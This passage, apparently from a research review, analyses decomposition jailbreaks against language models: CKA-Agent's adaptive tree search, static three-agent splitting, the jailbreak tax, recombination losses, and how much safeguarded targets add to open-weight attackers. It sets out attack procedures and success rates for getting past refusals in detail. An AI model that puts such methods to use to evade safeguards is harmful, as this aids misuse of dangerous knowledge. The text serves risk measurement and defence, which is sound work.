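Brown and colleagues then tried to improve the sub-questions. They had o3-mini split 700 harmless exam questions into three, six or twelve parts and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the results. The fine-tuning took 40 minutes on eight graphics processors. One exam question describes Australian pupils working at computers and asks whether they are quiet, noisy, happy or sad. Two of its sub-questions are whether the missing word concerns noise or mood, and which of the four words describes a low level of sound. Such examples contain no dangerous knowledge, so producing them does not conflict with a teacher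 model's safety training, however strong.

With the fine-tuned decomposer, success rose from 45.3% to 50.6% on GPT-5 and from 52.0% to 68.8% on o3. The composer was still the ordinary Qwen model, so anything the decomposer had learned could affect the final answer only through its sub-questions. If it had learned biology, its sub-questions should have contained useful hints even without a strong target. But when ordinary Qwen answered the sub-questions, fine-tuning the decomposer raised accuracy by only 2 points with three or six sub-questions and lowered it by about 1 point with nine. The fine-tuned decomposer therefore seems to write better sub-questions, which help only when the model answering them has more knowledge than Qwen.

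"Better" could mean more informative or less likely to be refused, and the experiment does not separate the two. The improved attack also used more sub-questions as well as the new decomposer, so some of the gain may come from the number of sub-questions alone.

The benefit also varied a lot between targets. The attack's score rose by 13 points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6 on GPT-4o and 4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It rose by 3 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is within the margin of error, and fell by 1 on o3-mini. The attack already scored around 80% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, so the remaining errors may have come from the composer, and better questions would not fix those. Even the gain on GPT-5 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, if the paper's margins are standard errors. The evidence that decomposing skill matters comes mainly from o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it may not carry over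 to open tasks, where a decomposer has no answer options to work from.

### Choosing questions after reading the answers

Adaptive decomposition addresses the puzzle more directly, because the attacker does not need a full plan at the start and can use each answer to choose the next question. How much this helps depends on the task. Wu and colleagues found no gain from it on mathematics and reading questions, where later sub-questions rarely depend on earlier answers. In the Vienna example, the question about the university did depend on an earlier answer.

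CKA-Agent, the adaptive attack built by Wei and colleagues, organises its questions as a tree and works roughly as follows:

1. The attacker model reads the questions and answers on the current branch and decides whether they are enough for a final answer.
2. If they are not, it writes one new sub-question when the direction is clear, or up to three when several routes look possible.
3. The target answers each one separately. The attacker model scores each question for how well it serves the goal and each answer for how much it reveals, with refusals scoring low.
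4. The attack continues from the question with the highest combined score, until it has enough material or the branch is five questions deep.
5. The composer writes a final text and a judge model checks it. If the text fails, a new round begins from a question that the attack has asked but not yet followed up. There are at most five rounds.

If the target refused to name the river in the Vienna example, a static attack would be left with only the latitude and its other planned questions. An adaptive attack could replace the river question with one about which language most people in the city speak.

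To choose where a new round starts, CKA-Agent takes the question with the highest value of

*f* + 1.414 × √(ln *N*ₚ / *N*),

where *f* is the question's score, *N* is how often the search has visited it, and *N*ₚ is how often it has visited the question before it on the branch. This is a standard search rule that balances promising lines against neglected ones. After one failed round, however, every question still available has *N* = 1 and *N*ₚ = 2, so the second term is the same for all of them and the highest score wins. Between 92% and 95% of CKA-Agent's successes came in the first two rounds. The balancing term can therefore have affected few of them, and most of the work was done by the attacker model's own scoring and its choice of questions.

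### What the comparison with static decomposition shows

When both attacks used the same attacker model, a modified Qwen3 32B, CKA-Agent's full-success rate on HarmBench was 15 to 21 percentage points higher than that of the static three-agent attack. Wei and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the attacker's prior knowledge is a weak basis for decomposition and that the target's answers have to guide the process. But the two attacks also differ in ways other than adaptivity, so adaptivity may not explain the whole gap.

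The most serious difference is that CKA-Agent had up to five judged tries and the static attack had one. Repetition alone can greatly raise a success rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per try succeeds about 60% of the time within 90 independent tries. The static attack succeeded on 78.6% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5. If a second try had the same independent chance, the success rate would rise to 1 − 0.214², or about 95%, close to CKA-Agent's 96%. The true figure would be lower, because an attack that fails on a request once is likely to fail on it again. A fair test would rerun the static attack up to five times under the same judge, but Wei and colleagues report no such test.

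CKA-Agent could also ask more questions than the static attack, which used two to five per request, while CKA-Agent could ask up to 15 in its first round alone. The results on the BSD test suggest that asking more questions would help even without adaptation.

The comparison is closest to fair in the first round, because the judge has not yet returned any feedback. CKA-Agent typically succeeded on 80% to 95% of requests in that round, compared with 76% to 83% for the static attack across the two sets of requests. CKA-Agent probably keeps some advantage, but it could be much smaller than 15 points on some targets.

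Searching and retrying probably don't explain all of CKA-Agent's advantage over the static attack. DAMON, an earlier attack that also searches a tree, plans from the attacker's side by choosing among dialogue states or predefined strategies. On StrongREJECT requests to GPT-oss-120B, DAMON with the same composer fully succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the static attack and 98.2% for CKA-Agent. A tree search that makes less use of the target's answers therefore did worse than no search. CKA-Agent still fully succeeded 93.9% of the time when its branches were limited to three questions, so it did not need long chains of questions to do well on this test.

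Without any target, the attacker model fulfilled 98 of the 126 HarmBench requests. The static attack, which splits the request in advance and consults a much better-defended model, fulfilled between 96 and 103, depending on the target. The totals are about the same, as the puzzle predicts. However, the two methods may have fulfilled different requests, because a bad split may spoil an answer that the attacker model could have given to the whole request.

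CKA-Agent fulfilled 26 or 27 of the 28 requests that the attacker model had failed to fulfill alone. If this is due to the target's answers, an adaptive attacker can get past the puzzle in most of the cases where it applies. Two figures needed to support that conclusion are missing: how many of the 28 the static attack fulfilled, and how many the attacker model would have fulfilled by itself with five judged tries.

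### More capable attacker models

The broadest evidence on attacker capability comes from jailbreaks that rewrite or escalate a request. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the refusal training from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets in more than 600 pairings. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, and success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's.

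They describe this with the gap δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*), where *a* and *t* are the exam scores of attacker and target and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Their median trend is

logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target score the same, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. When the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, it gives about 8%. A request counts as fulfilled if any of up to 25 tries worked.

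Decomposition may not follow the same curve. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of the exam than on the scientific and technical parts, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion. A decomposer doesn't have to persuade the target of anything. In the BSD experiment, the same small Qwen model scored 13.3% on GPT-5 with PAIR, which rewrites the request, and 45.3% with decomposition. Qwen could score about 30% by itself, which makes the contrast less dramatic, but decomposition still did better than Qwen working alone.

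Few experiments vary the attacker model in a decomposition attack. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, for example, keeps the decomposer fixed to compare targets. Jones and colleagues tried two attacker models on 130 hacking scripts, with Claude 3 Opus as the target and GPT-4 as the judge. Mistral 7B succeeded on 2.3% of the scripts alone and 5.4% with the target's help, while the larger Mixtral 8x7B rose from 10.8% to 21.5%. The stronger attacker gained more, but each attacker both wrote the harmless tasks and produced the final script, so the larger gain could come from either skill.

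Brown and colleagues replaced the small Qwen model with four much larger open ones, and the success rate on GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to between 71% and 78%. This increase overstates the value of better decomposition, because larger models can also answer more of the questions on their own. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both with and without GPT-5's help.

Nobody has yet established how little skill an attacker needs. Wei and colleagues tested CKA-Agent with a weaker composer but kept the 32-billion-parameter attacker model, arguing that a weaker one would reason too poorly and format its output too unreliably for the search to work. Adaptive decomposition may therefore require general reasoning ability, which open models increasingly have, instead of subject knowledge. Wei and colleagues plan to test this with attackers that can reason but know little about the subject.

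## What is lost when the answers are recombined

Even an attacker model that asks good questions has to combine the target's replies into a single answer. Quality can be lost at several points, so that answer can be worse than the one a willing target would have given to the whole request.

### Where quality is lost

The decomposer may fail to ask for something the answer depends on. In the Vienna example, the attacker model would have been left with four cities without the question about the university. A refused or partial reply can leave the same gap.

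A sub-question can also lose its context. If someone baking a large rye loaf at high altitude asks about baking times without mentioning the flour or the altitude, they will get a time for an ordinary loaf. An attacker has a reason to omit such details, because they can reveal what the question is for. The sub-questions a target model is most willing to answer may therefore get the most generic replies.

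Correct replies may not fit together. If one conversation gives the quantities for a small loaf and another gives the baking time for a large one, the bread will burn even though both answers are correct. A target that answered the whole request at once would be more likely to keep the quantities and baking time consistent.

The composer may also be unable to tell whether a reply is correct. If the target had dated the university in Vienna to 1465 instead of 1365, the composer would probably have answered "Bratislava", which got its first university in 1465. The more an attacker model depends on the target's knowledge, the less likely it is to catch such an error.

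Research on a harmless task, converting plain-language questions into database queries, gives some idea of which of these problems matter most. In *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini split 82 questions into 258 sub-questions. Human annotators judged 250 of the sub-questions (96.9%) to be relevant and logically correct steps, and 76 of the 82 questions had only valid steps. The study concludes that bad sub-questions are unlikely to be the main source of errors, but that valid ones can still be incomplete, in the wrong order or combined at the wrong scope. For example, a retailer might want a list of its Paris customers who spend more than average. "What is the average spend?" is a valid step, but the list will be wrong if the average covers every branch and the retailer meant only Paris.

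### How errors multiply

If an answer needs *n* pieces, and each is independently right with probability *p*, the whole answer is right with probability *p*ⁿ. A five-piece answer is right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) if each piece is right 90% of the time, and about 17% of the time (0.7⁵) if each is right 70% of the time. For the whole answer to be right 90% of the time, each of the five pieces would need to be right about 98% of the time.

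The 59% figure leaves out two of the losses above. If the decomposer asks for everything necessary nine times in ten, and the composer fits correct pieces together properly nine times in ten, the figure falls to 48%.

Errors in the pieces are unlikely to be fully independent. A target that is weak on a subject will tend to get several pieces wrong at once, so more of the recombined answers are entirely right than if the errors were spread out. If each of five pieces is right 90% of the time, the whole is right 90% of the time when the errors always occur together, and only 50% of the time when no two ever do.

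An attacker can also collect several answers for each piece. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker model can recognise a correct one:

| Answers collected for each piece | Each piece right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| One, right 70% of the time | 70% | 17% |
| Three, and the composer takes the majority | 78% | 30% |
| Three, and the composer recognises a correct one | 97% | 87% |

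The last two rows assume that the three answers are independent. A target asked the same question three times may repeat the same mistake, so an attacker gains more from checking the fact with a different question. In the Vienna example, asking which language most people in the city speak would have exposed the wrong date, because the answer, German, does not fit Bratislava.

Extra routes to an answer work best against refusals, which are much easier to recognise than errors. A static attack can probably survive some refusals, although Wei and colleagues argue that it fails if the target blocks any one of its sub-questions. GPT-5 answered only about half of the sub-questions on the BSD biology test. If refusals were independent, it would have answered all six sub-questions in a set about 1% of the time. Yet the attack scored about 15 points more than the composer alone. Refusals may have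 clustered on certain questions, or the composer may have needed only some of the answers.

The last explanation is plausible for a multiple-choice test, where ruling out three options is enough. The simple multiplication fits a procedure better, since one wrong step can ruin the result.

### When the target would have answered anyway

On a question that the target refuses, an attack's gain over asking directly combines two effects:

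gain = benefit of avoiding the refusal − cost of splitting and recombining.

An experiment on refused questions measures only the combined effect of avoiding the refusal and of splitting the question and recombining the answers. If the target is willing to answer the question directly, there is no refusal to avoid, so any remaining difference between the direct answer and the recombined one is the loss from splitting and recombining.

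Brown and colleagues compared decomposition with direct questioning on WMDP biology questions, which leading models almost never refuse, and found that decomposition scored lower. They plot the loss but don't state its exact size.

This is the cleanest available evidence that recombining answers lowers performance, but the size of the loss on WMDP may differ from that on a long task. WMDP questions mostly test recall, so splitting them can help little. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), letting models reason before answering raised accuracy on WMDP biology by only about 1 point, compared with 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. A task with many steps might benefit from being split, as the two-part questions in the 2020 experiments by Perez and colleagues did, but it would also give the composer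 more opportunities to make mistakes.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from using a weak composer. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues used one model throughout on harmless questions, accuracy was about 4 points lower with isolated sub-questions than with step-by-step reasoning in one context. Splitting can therefore reduce accuracy even when the composer is as capable as the model that answers the sub-questions.

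Other results from Brown and colleagues fit this account. On their easier set of biology questions, directly asking a version of Llama 3.1 8B without refusals produced higher scores than using decomposition against the ordinary version, even when the attacker also jailbroke refused sub-questions.

On the BSD test, the best jailbreaks that kept the question whole beat ordinary decomposition by about 9 points against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Decomposition closed nearly all of that gap in a separate test against Gemini 2.5, where a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters replaced a smaller model in splitting the questions and recombining the answers. This suggests that the smaller model caused much of the gap, although the larger one could also answer more of the questions by itself.

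### Empty answers and the jailbreak tax

Researchers first studied this kind of loss in ordinary jailbreaks. An early paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and found the answers were generally empty or incoherent. In another of their examples, the model did not refuse but only repeated the request as a list of fragments.

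Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). A scoring method that checked only for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes two experiments that separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability. The first applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests sent to Dolphin, a model without refusal training. Since Dolphin was already willing to answer, differences in quality had to come from the jailbreaks. The second applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to reduce answer quality most. In an earlier version of the paper, some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's exam score from 78% to 35%, even excluding replies that failed to choose an option.

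*The Jailbreak Tax* (by Nikolić, Sun and colleagues) turned this loss into a standard measure. The difficulty with real harmful requests is that nobody outside the company can usually see what the target would have answered if it were willing. Nikolić and colleagues got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They did so in three ways: with an instruction to refuse the subject, with fine-tuning, and by rewording arithmetic problems so that they mentioned things like bombs. They then measured

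jailbreak tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*,

where *B* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is the accuracy of the jailbroken answers, leaving out refusals.

The tax varied widely between jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. With PAIR, the tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the answers the model gave were correct. Two other jailbreaks, fine-tuning away the refusals and filling the prompt with examples of compliance, reduced accuracy only slightly, which shows that getting past a refusal does not have to make the answers less accurate.

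The reworded arithmetic problems tested the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training, and it refused 92.8% of them. PAIR and TAP got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. The baseline was a set of problems reworded to mention unicorns and potions, so that errors caused by strange wording alone would not count toward the tax.

PAIR was also among the most effective jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT experiments. The two results are compatible because StrongREJECT's formula doesn't include correctness. Maths may also be unusually sensitive to PAIR, since a small change to a problem can change its answer.

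None of the eight jailbreaks in *The Jailbreak Tax* was a decomposition attack, so its 91% and near-zero figures should not be applied to one. PAIR wraps the question in a distracting story, which can confuse the target. A decomposition attack asks plain questions that the target may answer well, and much of the loss can come later, when the attacker model recombines the replies.

### Stronger target models

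*The Jailbreak Tax* found no reduction in the loss as Llama models grew from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic later found a clear reduction across newer and more capable models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions and kept the best of ten prompting methods for each. The average loss, relative to normal accuracy, was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning setting. The table shows accuracy without a jailbreak and the average with one:

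| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of the remaining loss for Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning test, which involves long, multi-step procedures. On the other four tests, the average relative loss is about 3.5%. In a preliminary experiment with research tasks for agents, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40% on average under nine jailbreaks. Part of that loss came from making the agent work in code.

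The two studies used quite different attacks. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encode the question in a cipher, which more capable models are better at decoding. None of the 28 uses a second model to rewrite the question, as PAIR and TAP do, so the study does not show whether the largest losses from 2025 persist. None is a decomposition attack either. A few cut the question into fragments, but they send the fragments in a single prompt.

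For the same reason, the tax may not fall for decomposition attacks as target models get stronger. A stronger target can decode a cipher more reliably and answer sub-questions better, but it does not make the attacker's composer more capable.

### What expert grading would have to measure

No study of decomposition attacks appears to have had specialists in the relevant field grade the recombined answers. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* relied on four judge models, and the doctoral researchers who rated CKA-Agent's texts came from electrical engineering and computer science.

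In *SciHazard* (2026), a study of other attacks, doctoral candidates graded answers to 173 high-risk scientific requests in their own fields. They had to separate workable harmful knowledge from invented science and harmless alternatives, and identify the bottlenecks in carrying out the procedure. They then rated how executable each answer was and how much new risk it added. The same criteria would suit recombined answers.

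In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), chemistry experts independently assessed each pair of answers before seeing a model's comparison of it, so the model's reasoning could not influence their first judgement. The model's comparisons impressed the experts, but they found that the comparisons contained occasional numerical errors and were sometimes too generous to the answer the model rated higher.

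To measure what is lost in recombining, experts would have to compare the composer's text with the same target's answer to the whole request, without knowing which was which. This requires a version of the target that does not refuse, and *The Jailbreak Tax* urges developers to give researchers access to such versions. The experts would also need to grade each of the target's replies separately. If the replies were correct and complete but the final text was wrong, the error would have come from the composer. If the replies were correct but something was missing, the cause would be the decomposer or a refusal.

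Experts would have to say whether each error is fatal and whether a novice would notice it, because an average quality score would not show either.

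## What the target adds to what the attacker already has

A recombined answer can be correct even if the target model contributed nothing, because the attacker model might have been able to write it alone. In 2024, Jones and colleagues tested for this by giving the hard but harmless parts of a task to a leading model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one that rarely refuses. If the pair succeeds more often than either model does alone, the target has probably added something.

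### Hard but harmless, easy but harmful

Their formal threat model gives the attacker a set of models *M* and a test *r*, which returns 1 if an output has the desired harmful property and 0 if it doesn't. At turn *n*, the attacker reads the transcript τ of all earlier prompts and outputs, then picks the next prompt and the model that will receive it:

*a*(*M*, τ, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ)

The chosen model returns an output *o*ₙ, and the attacker wins if *r*(*o*ₙ) = 1. Otherwise the attacker tries again, up to *N* turns. The winning output can come from any model in the set, so the target can follow its rules throughout and still contribute.

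Jones and colleagues compared each pair of models with two single-model controls. In one, the model attempted the whole task without splitting it. In the other, the model carried out every step of the split task, which shows whether a gain comes from the second model or just from the splitting.

For the experiment on code with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus wrote 100 programming problems and three possible flaws for each, which made 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4 judged that the code did its job and contained the flaw. Opus scored 0% in both controls.

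| Attacker model | Alone, whole task | Alone, split task | With Claude 3 Opus | Gain over its better score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10 points |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4 points |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39 points |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% | 25 points |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% | 6 points |

The Llama 2 70B result, 43% against about 3%, is the most striking in the paper, but it is also the largest of the five gains. Mixtral could already do a quarter of the tasks alone, and its gain of 6 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error. Splitting alone lowered the scores of Mistral and Mixtral, so it does not explain their gains with Opus.

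Llama 2 70B's low starting score may also exaggerate what Opus contributed. Mistral 7B has a tenth of the parameters and did far better alone. Jones and colleagues used the standard chat versions of Llama 2, with their safety training intact, so the 70B model's 2% score could partly reflect refusals rather than inability. They report that most of the open models nearly always answered, which counts somewhat against this explanation. If refusals did lower the score, an attacker who removed the safety training would start from a higher score and gain less from the target.

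In the automated experiment on hacking scripts, Opus solved three related harmless tasks for each script, and Mixtral used the solutions as worked examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5% (from 14 to 28 of the 130 scripts). When Mixtral did every step itself, it succeeded on only 8.5%, so the improvement seems to come from Opus's solutions.

Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in that family, shows why this control is necessary. It scored 3.8% on whole tasks and 13.1% when it used solutions from Opus, an apparent gain of 9 points. But it scored 10.8% when it split the tasks and solved the parts by itself, so about 7 of the 9 points came from the procedure. Haiku sometimes refused these tasks, and worked examples in its prompt may have made it more willing to attempt them.

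GPT-4 was the only judge in both coding experiments. Jones and colleagues explain that expert labels for the 12,000 outputs in the first experiment would have cost too much, and that even some of their own team struggled to assess correctness without a language model's help. They argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is large enough to hold up despite errors by the judge. This argument is convincing for Llama 2 70B but not for Mixtral's 6-point difference. Both sets of tasks were synthetic, written by Opus.

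An experiment on explicit images gives some support that doesn't depend on a judge model. The researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method produced each one. On three sets of scenes, a pair of image generators succeeded 14%, 30% and 54% of the time, compared with 4%, 2% and 12% at best for a single generator.

Brown and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues give. If a target will do the whole task, an attacker has no reason to split it. The objection is weaker for the models that Jones and colleagues attacked, since Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet refused at least 96% of the hacking tasks. But these tasks can't show how much an attacker would gain from the later models.

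Brown and colleagues also criticise the lack of a comparison with established jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues concede that a good jailbreak might have done better on some of their tasks, but they expected combinations of models to matter more once jailbreaks became expensive or impossible. The later BSD results on GPT-5 fit this prediction: decomposition scored 45% and the best jailbreak scored 19%.

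### What a 97% success rate contains

The attacker models in those experiments were weak even in 2024. With a better one, more of the successes may need no target at all. Wei and colleagues tested this for CKA-Agent, their adaptive attack, by having its attacker model, a Qwen3 32B without refusals, respond to the 126 HarmBench requests on its own. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, the results overlap as follows:

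| | CKA-Agent succeeded | CKA-Agent failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model succeeded alone | 96 | 2 | 98 |
| Attacker model failed alone | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 122 | 4 | 126 |

CKA-Agent succeeded on 122 of 126 requests, or 96.8%. But the attacker model could fulfil 96 of those 122 without Gemini, so about four-fifths of the successes don't show that the target contributed anything. The attacker model's own success rate was 77.8%, which leaves a misuse uplift of 19 percentage points.

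The uplift could not have been much larger on this test, because the attacker model failed only 28 requests and even a perfect attack would have added 22 points. Wei and colleagues chose the requests because they seemed to need specialised knowledge. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests with a simple jailbreak. Requests that seem to need an expert can therefore be within reach of a mid-sized open model, at least by a judge model's standards.

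Wei and colleagues emphasise the 26 requests that succeeded only with the target and call Gemini an indispensable "knowledge oracle". The result is consistent with that description, since CKA-Agent fulfilled 93% of the requests that the attacker model could not fulfil alone and failed on only two that the attacker model had fulfilled.

However, the source of knowledge is not the only difference in this comparison. CKA-Agent also splits the request, collects several answers, composes a longer text from them and tries again if the judge rejects it. For retries alone to explain 26 successes out of 28, the attacker model would need about a 41% chance of success on each of five independent tries, on requests it had already failed once. That seems high, and CKA-Agent usually succeeded in its first round, so retries probably explain only part of the gain. Splitting and composing could explain more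 of it. If a direct answer failed for lack of detail, composing from several pages of notes could supply that detail even if the target had no more knowledge than the attacker model.

The number of extra successes was also 26 or 27 for all four targets. These quite different models might all know enough to fill the same gaps, but the procedure itself could also produce this pattern. Using Qwen3 32B as the target would separate the two explanations. Jones and colleagues included this kind of control in their coding and image experiments. The effect of splitting alone ranged from a 9-point loss for Mixtral to a 12-point gain for an image generator, so the size of the effect for CKA-Agent is hard to guess.

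### Larger open-weight attackers

Brown and colleagues deliberately made their BSD biology questions too hard for small models, which left more room for uplift. With Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker model, their improved attack gained about 21 points from GPT-5. They then repeated the experiment with four much larger open-weight models, using six sub-questions per attack and no fine-tuned decomposer.

| Attacker model | Alone | With GPT-5 | Gain | With Gemini 2.5 | Gain |
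|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points | 81% | 47 points |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 76% | 26 points | 83% | 33 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points | 88% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 points | 85% | 12 points |

Kimi K2's score on its own is calculated from its 33-point gain with Gemini 2.5. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B themselves refused some of the questions, which counted as wrong answers, and Brown and colleagues attribute the two models' low scores to these refusals.

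The large gains in the top two rows therefore do not mainly reflect what GPT-5 and Gemini knew. The four attacker models' scores differed by 39 points when they worked alone but by only 7 with GPT-5's help, as one would expect if the models had fairly similar knowledge but differed in willingness to answer. If Llama 3.1 405B without refusals would have scored 68%, like Qwen2.5-72B, its gain from GPT-5 would have been 3 points instead of 37.

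A serious attacker would probably remove the refusals first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, for example by fine-tuning that undoes the safety training. The two Qwen models are closer to this situation, and their gains are much smaller. Qwen2.5-72B gains 10 points with GPT-5, about twice the standard error. Qwen3-235B's measured gain is zero, with a standard error of 6 points, so a modest real gain or loss is quite possible.

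The way Brown and colleagues chose the questions also affects these baselines. The answer key came from agreement among three strong models, one of which was Qwen3, so a Qwen3 model had already answered every question "correctly" at least once. Qwen3-235B's 73% is therefore partly a product of the selection, and a poor estimate of how well open models would do on dangerous biology questions in general.

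The same filter makes uplift harder to detect for Qwen3. The agreement rule tended to remove questions that GPT-5 could answer and Qwen3 could not, including those that would have shown the most uplift. The final filter removed questions that Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B could answer, which lowered the baseline for small attackers. The test was built to find uplift for a weak attacker model and is much less suitable for measuring what a strong one gains.

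GPT-5's refusals may also have contributed to the zero gain, since it answered only about half of the small Qwen model's sub-questions. Qwen3-235B may have gained a few correct answers from GPT-5's replies and lost about as many by working from incomplete notes. Gemini 2.5 helped all four attacker models more than GPT-5 did.

Results in cybersecurity are less clear. Brown and colleagues found a smaller uplift on their 15 cybersecurity questions than on the biology ones, and attributed this partly to the targets refusing the cybersecurity questions less often. Fewer refusals would explain a smaller gain over asking the target directly, but not over using the attacker model alone, because a target that refuses less should be more useful to the attacker. With 15 questions, chance could account for much of the difference.

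### The gap in late 2026

How much a target can add today depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on 3 December 2026. It scored 337, which put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model from an American company, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

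Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger:

| Source | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The average from Epoch AI, a research group, corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The hacking estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its hacking tests, so they provide little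 guidance on biology or chemistry.

The general estimates may be too small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions aren't public. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data. Raschka points out that companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. That possibility matters less for decomposition attacks, since an outside attacker can't send sub-questions to those models.

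These figures make the older uplift experiments hard to apply to a current attacker. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5, 146.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 143.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but by spring 2026 an attacker could probably download a model about as capable as any of these targets, and would then have little reason to send sub-questions to GPT-5. The 21 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained from GPT-5 apply to an attacker limited to a small model from 2024.

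The targets have improved as well, so the relevant comparison is now between models like Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, and none of these experiments covers such a pair. The measured gap suggests that the target would add little on tasks that closed models could already do half a year ago, and more on tasks they have only recently learned. The uplift on a given task may therefore last only a few months, until an open model can do it alone.

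A few months can still matter when progress comes in jumps. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had observed. AISI doesn't assume that open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule. A target would probably be most useful to an attacker just after such a jump, but only if it answered the sub-questions.

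The gap also depends on the length of the task. On short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the long-task result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests, and it can't tell whether weak hacking skill or weak long-term planning stopped GLM-5.2. If planning is the problem, decomposition may not help much, because the attacker model still has to divide up the work and combine the results.

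Refusals did little to limit the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but a few retries got around this. This supports comparing decomposition attacks with an open model that never refuses.

### Speed, tools and complementary skills

Brown and colleagues anticipated that open models might catch up with closed ones. They give several arguments that a closed model could still help an attacker whose own model is just as capable.

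One thing the target can add is speed. Suppose an attacker has the same model as the company but can run it only on an ordinary processor, at about one token (a word or part of a word) per second. The company's hardware might produce 100 per second. Running a hundred times faster could make a real difference for tasks in which a model plans and tries many approaches.

Current prices weaken this argument for an attacker who can pay for hosting. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI put the cost of processing 100 million tokens at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On price alone, an attacker would choose the open models. But a hosting company can monitor its customers and block some requests. An attacker who wants to avoid this needs private hardware, and for that attacker speed could still be a reason to use a closed model.

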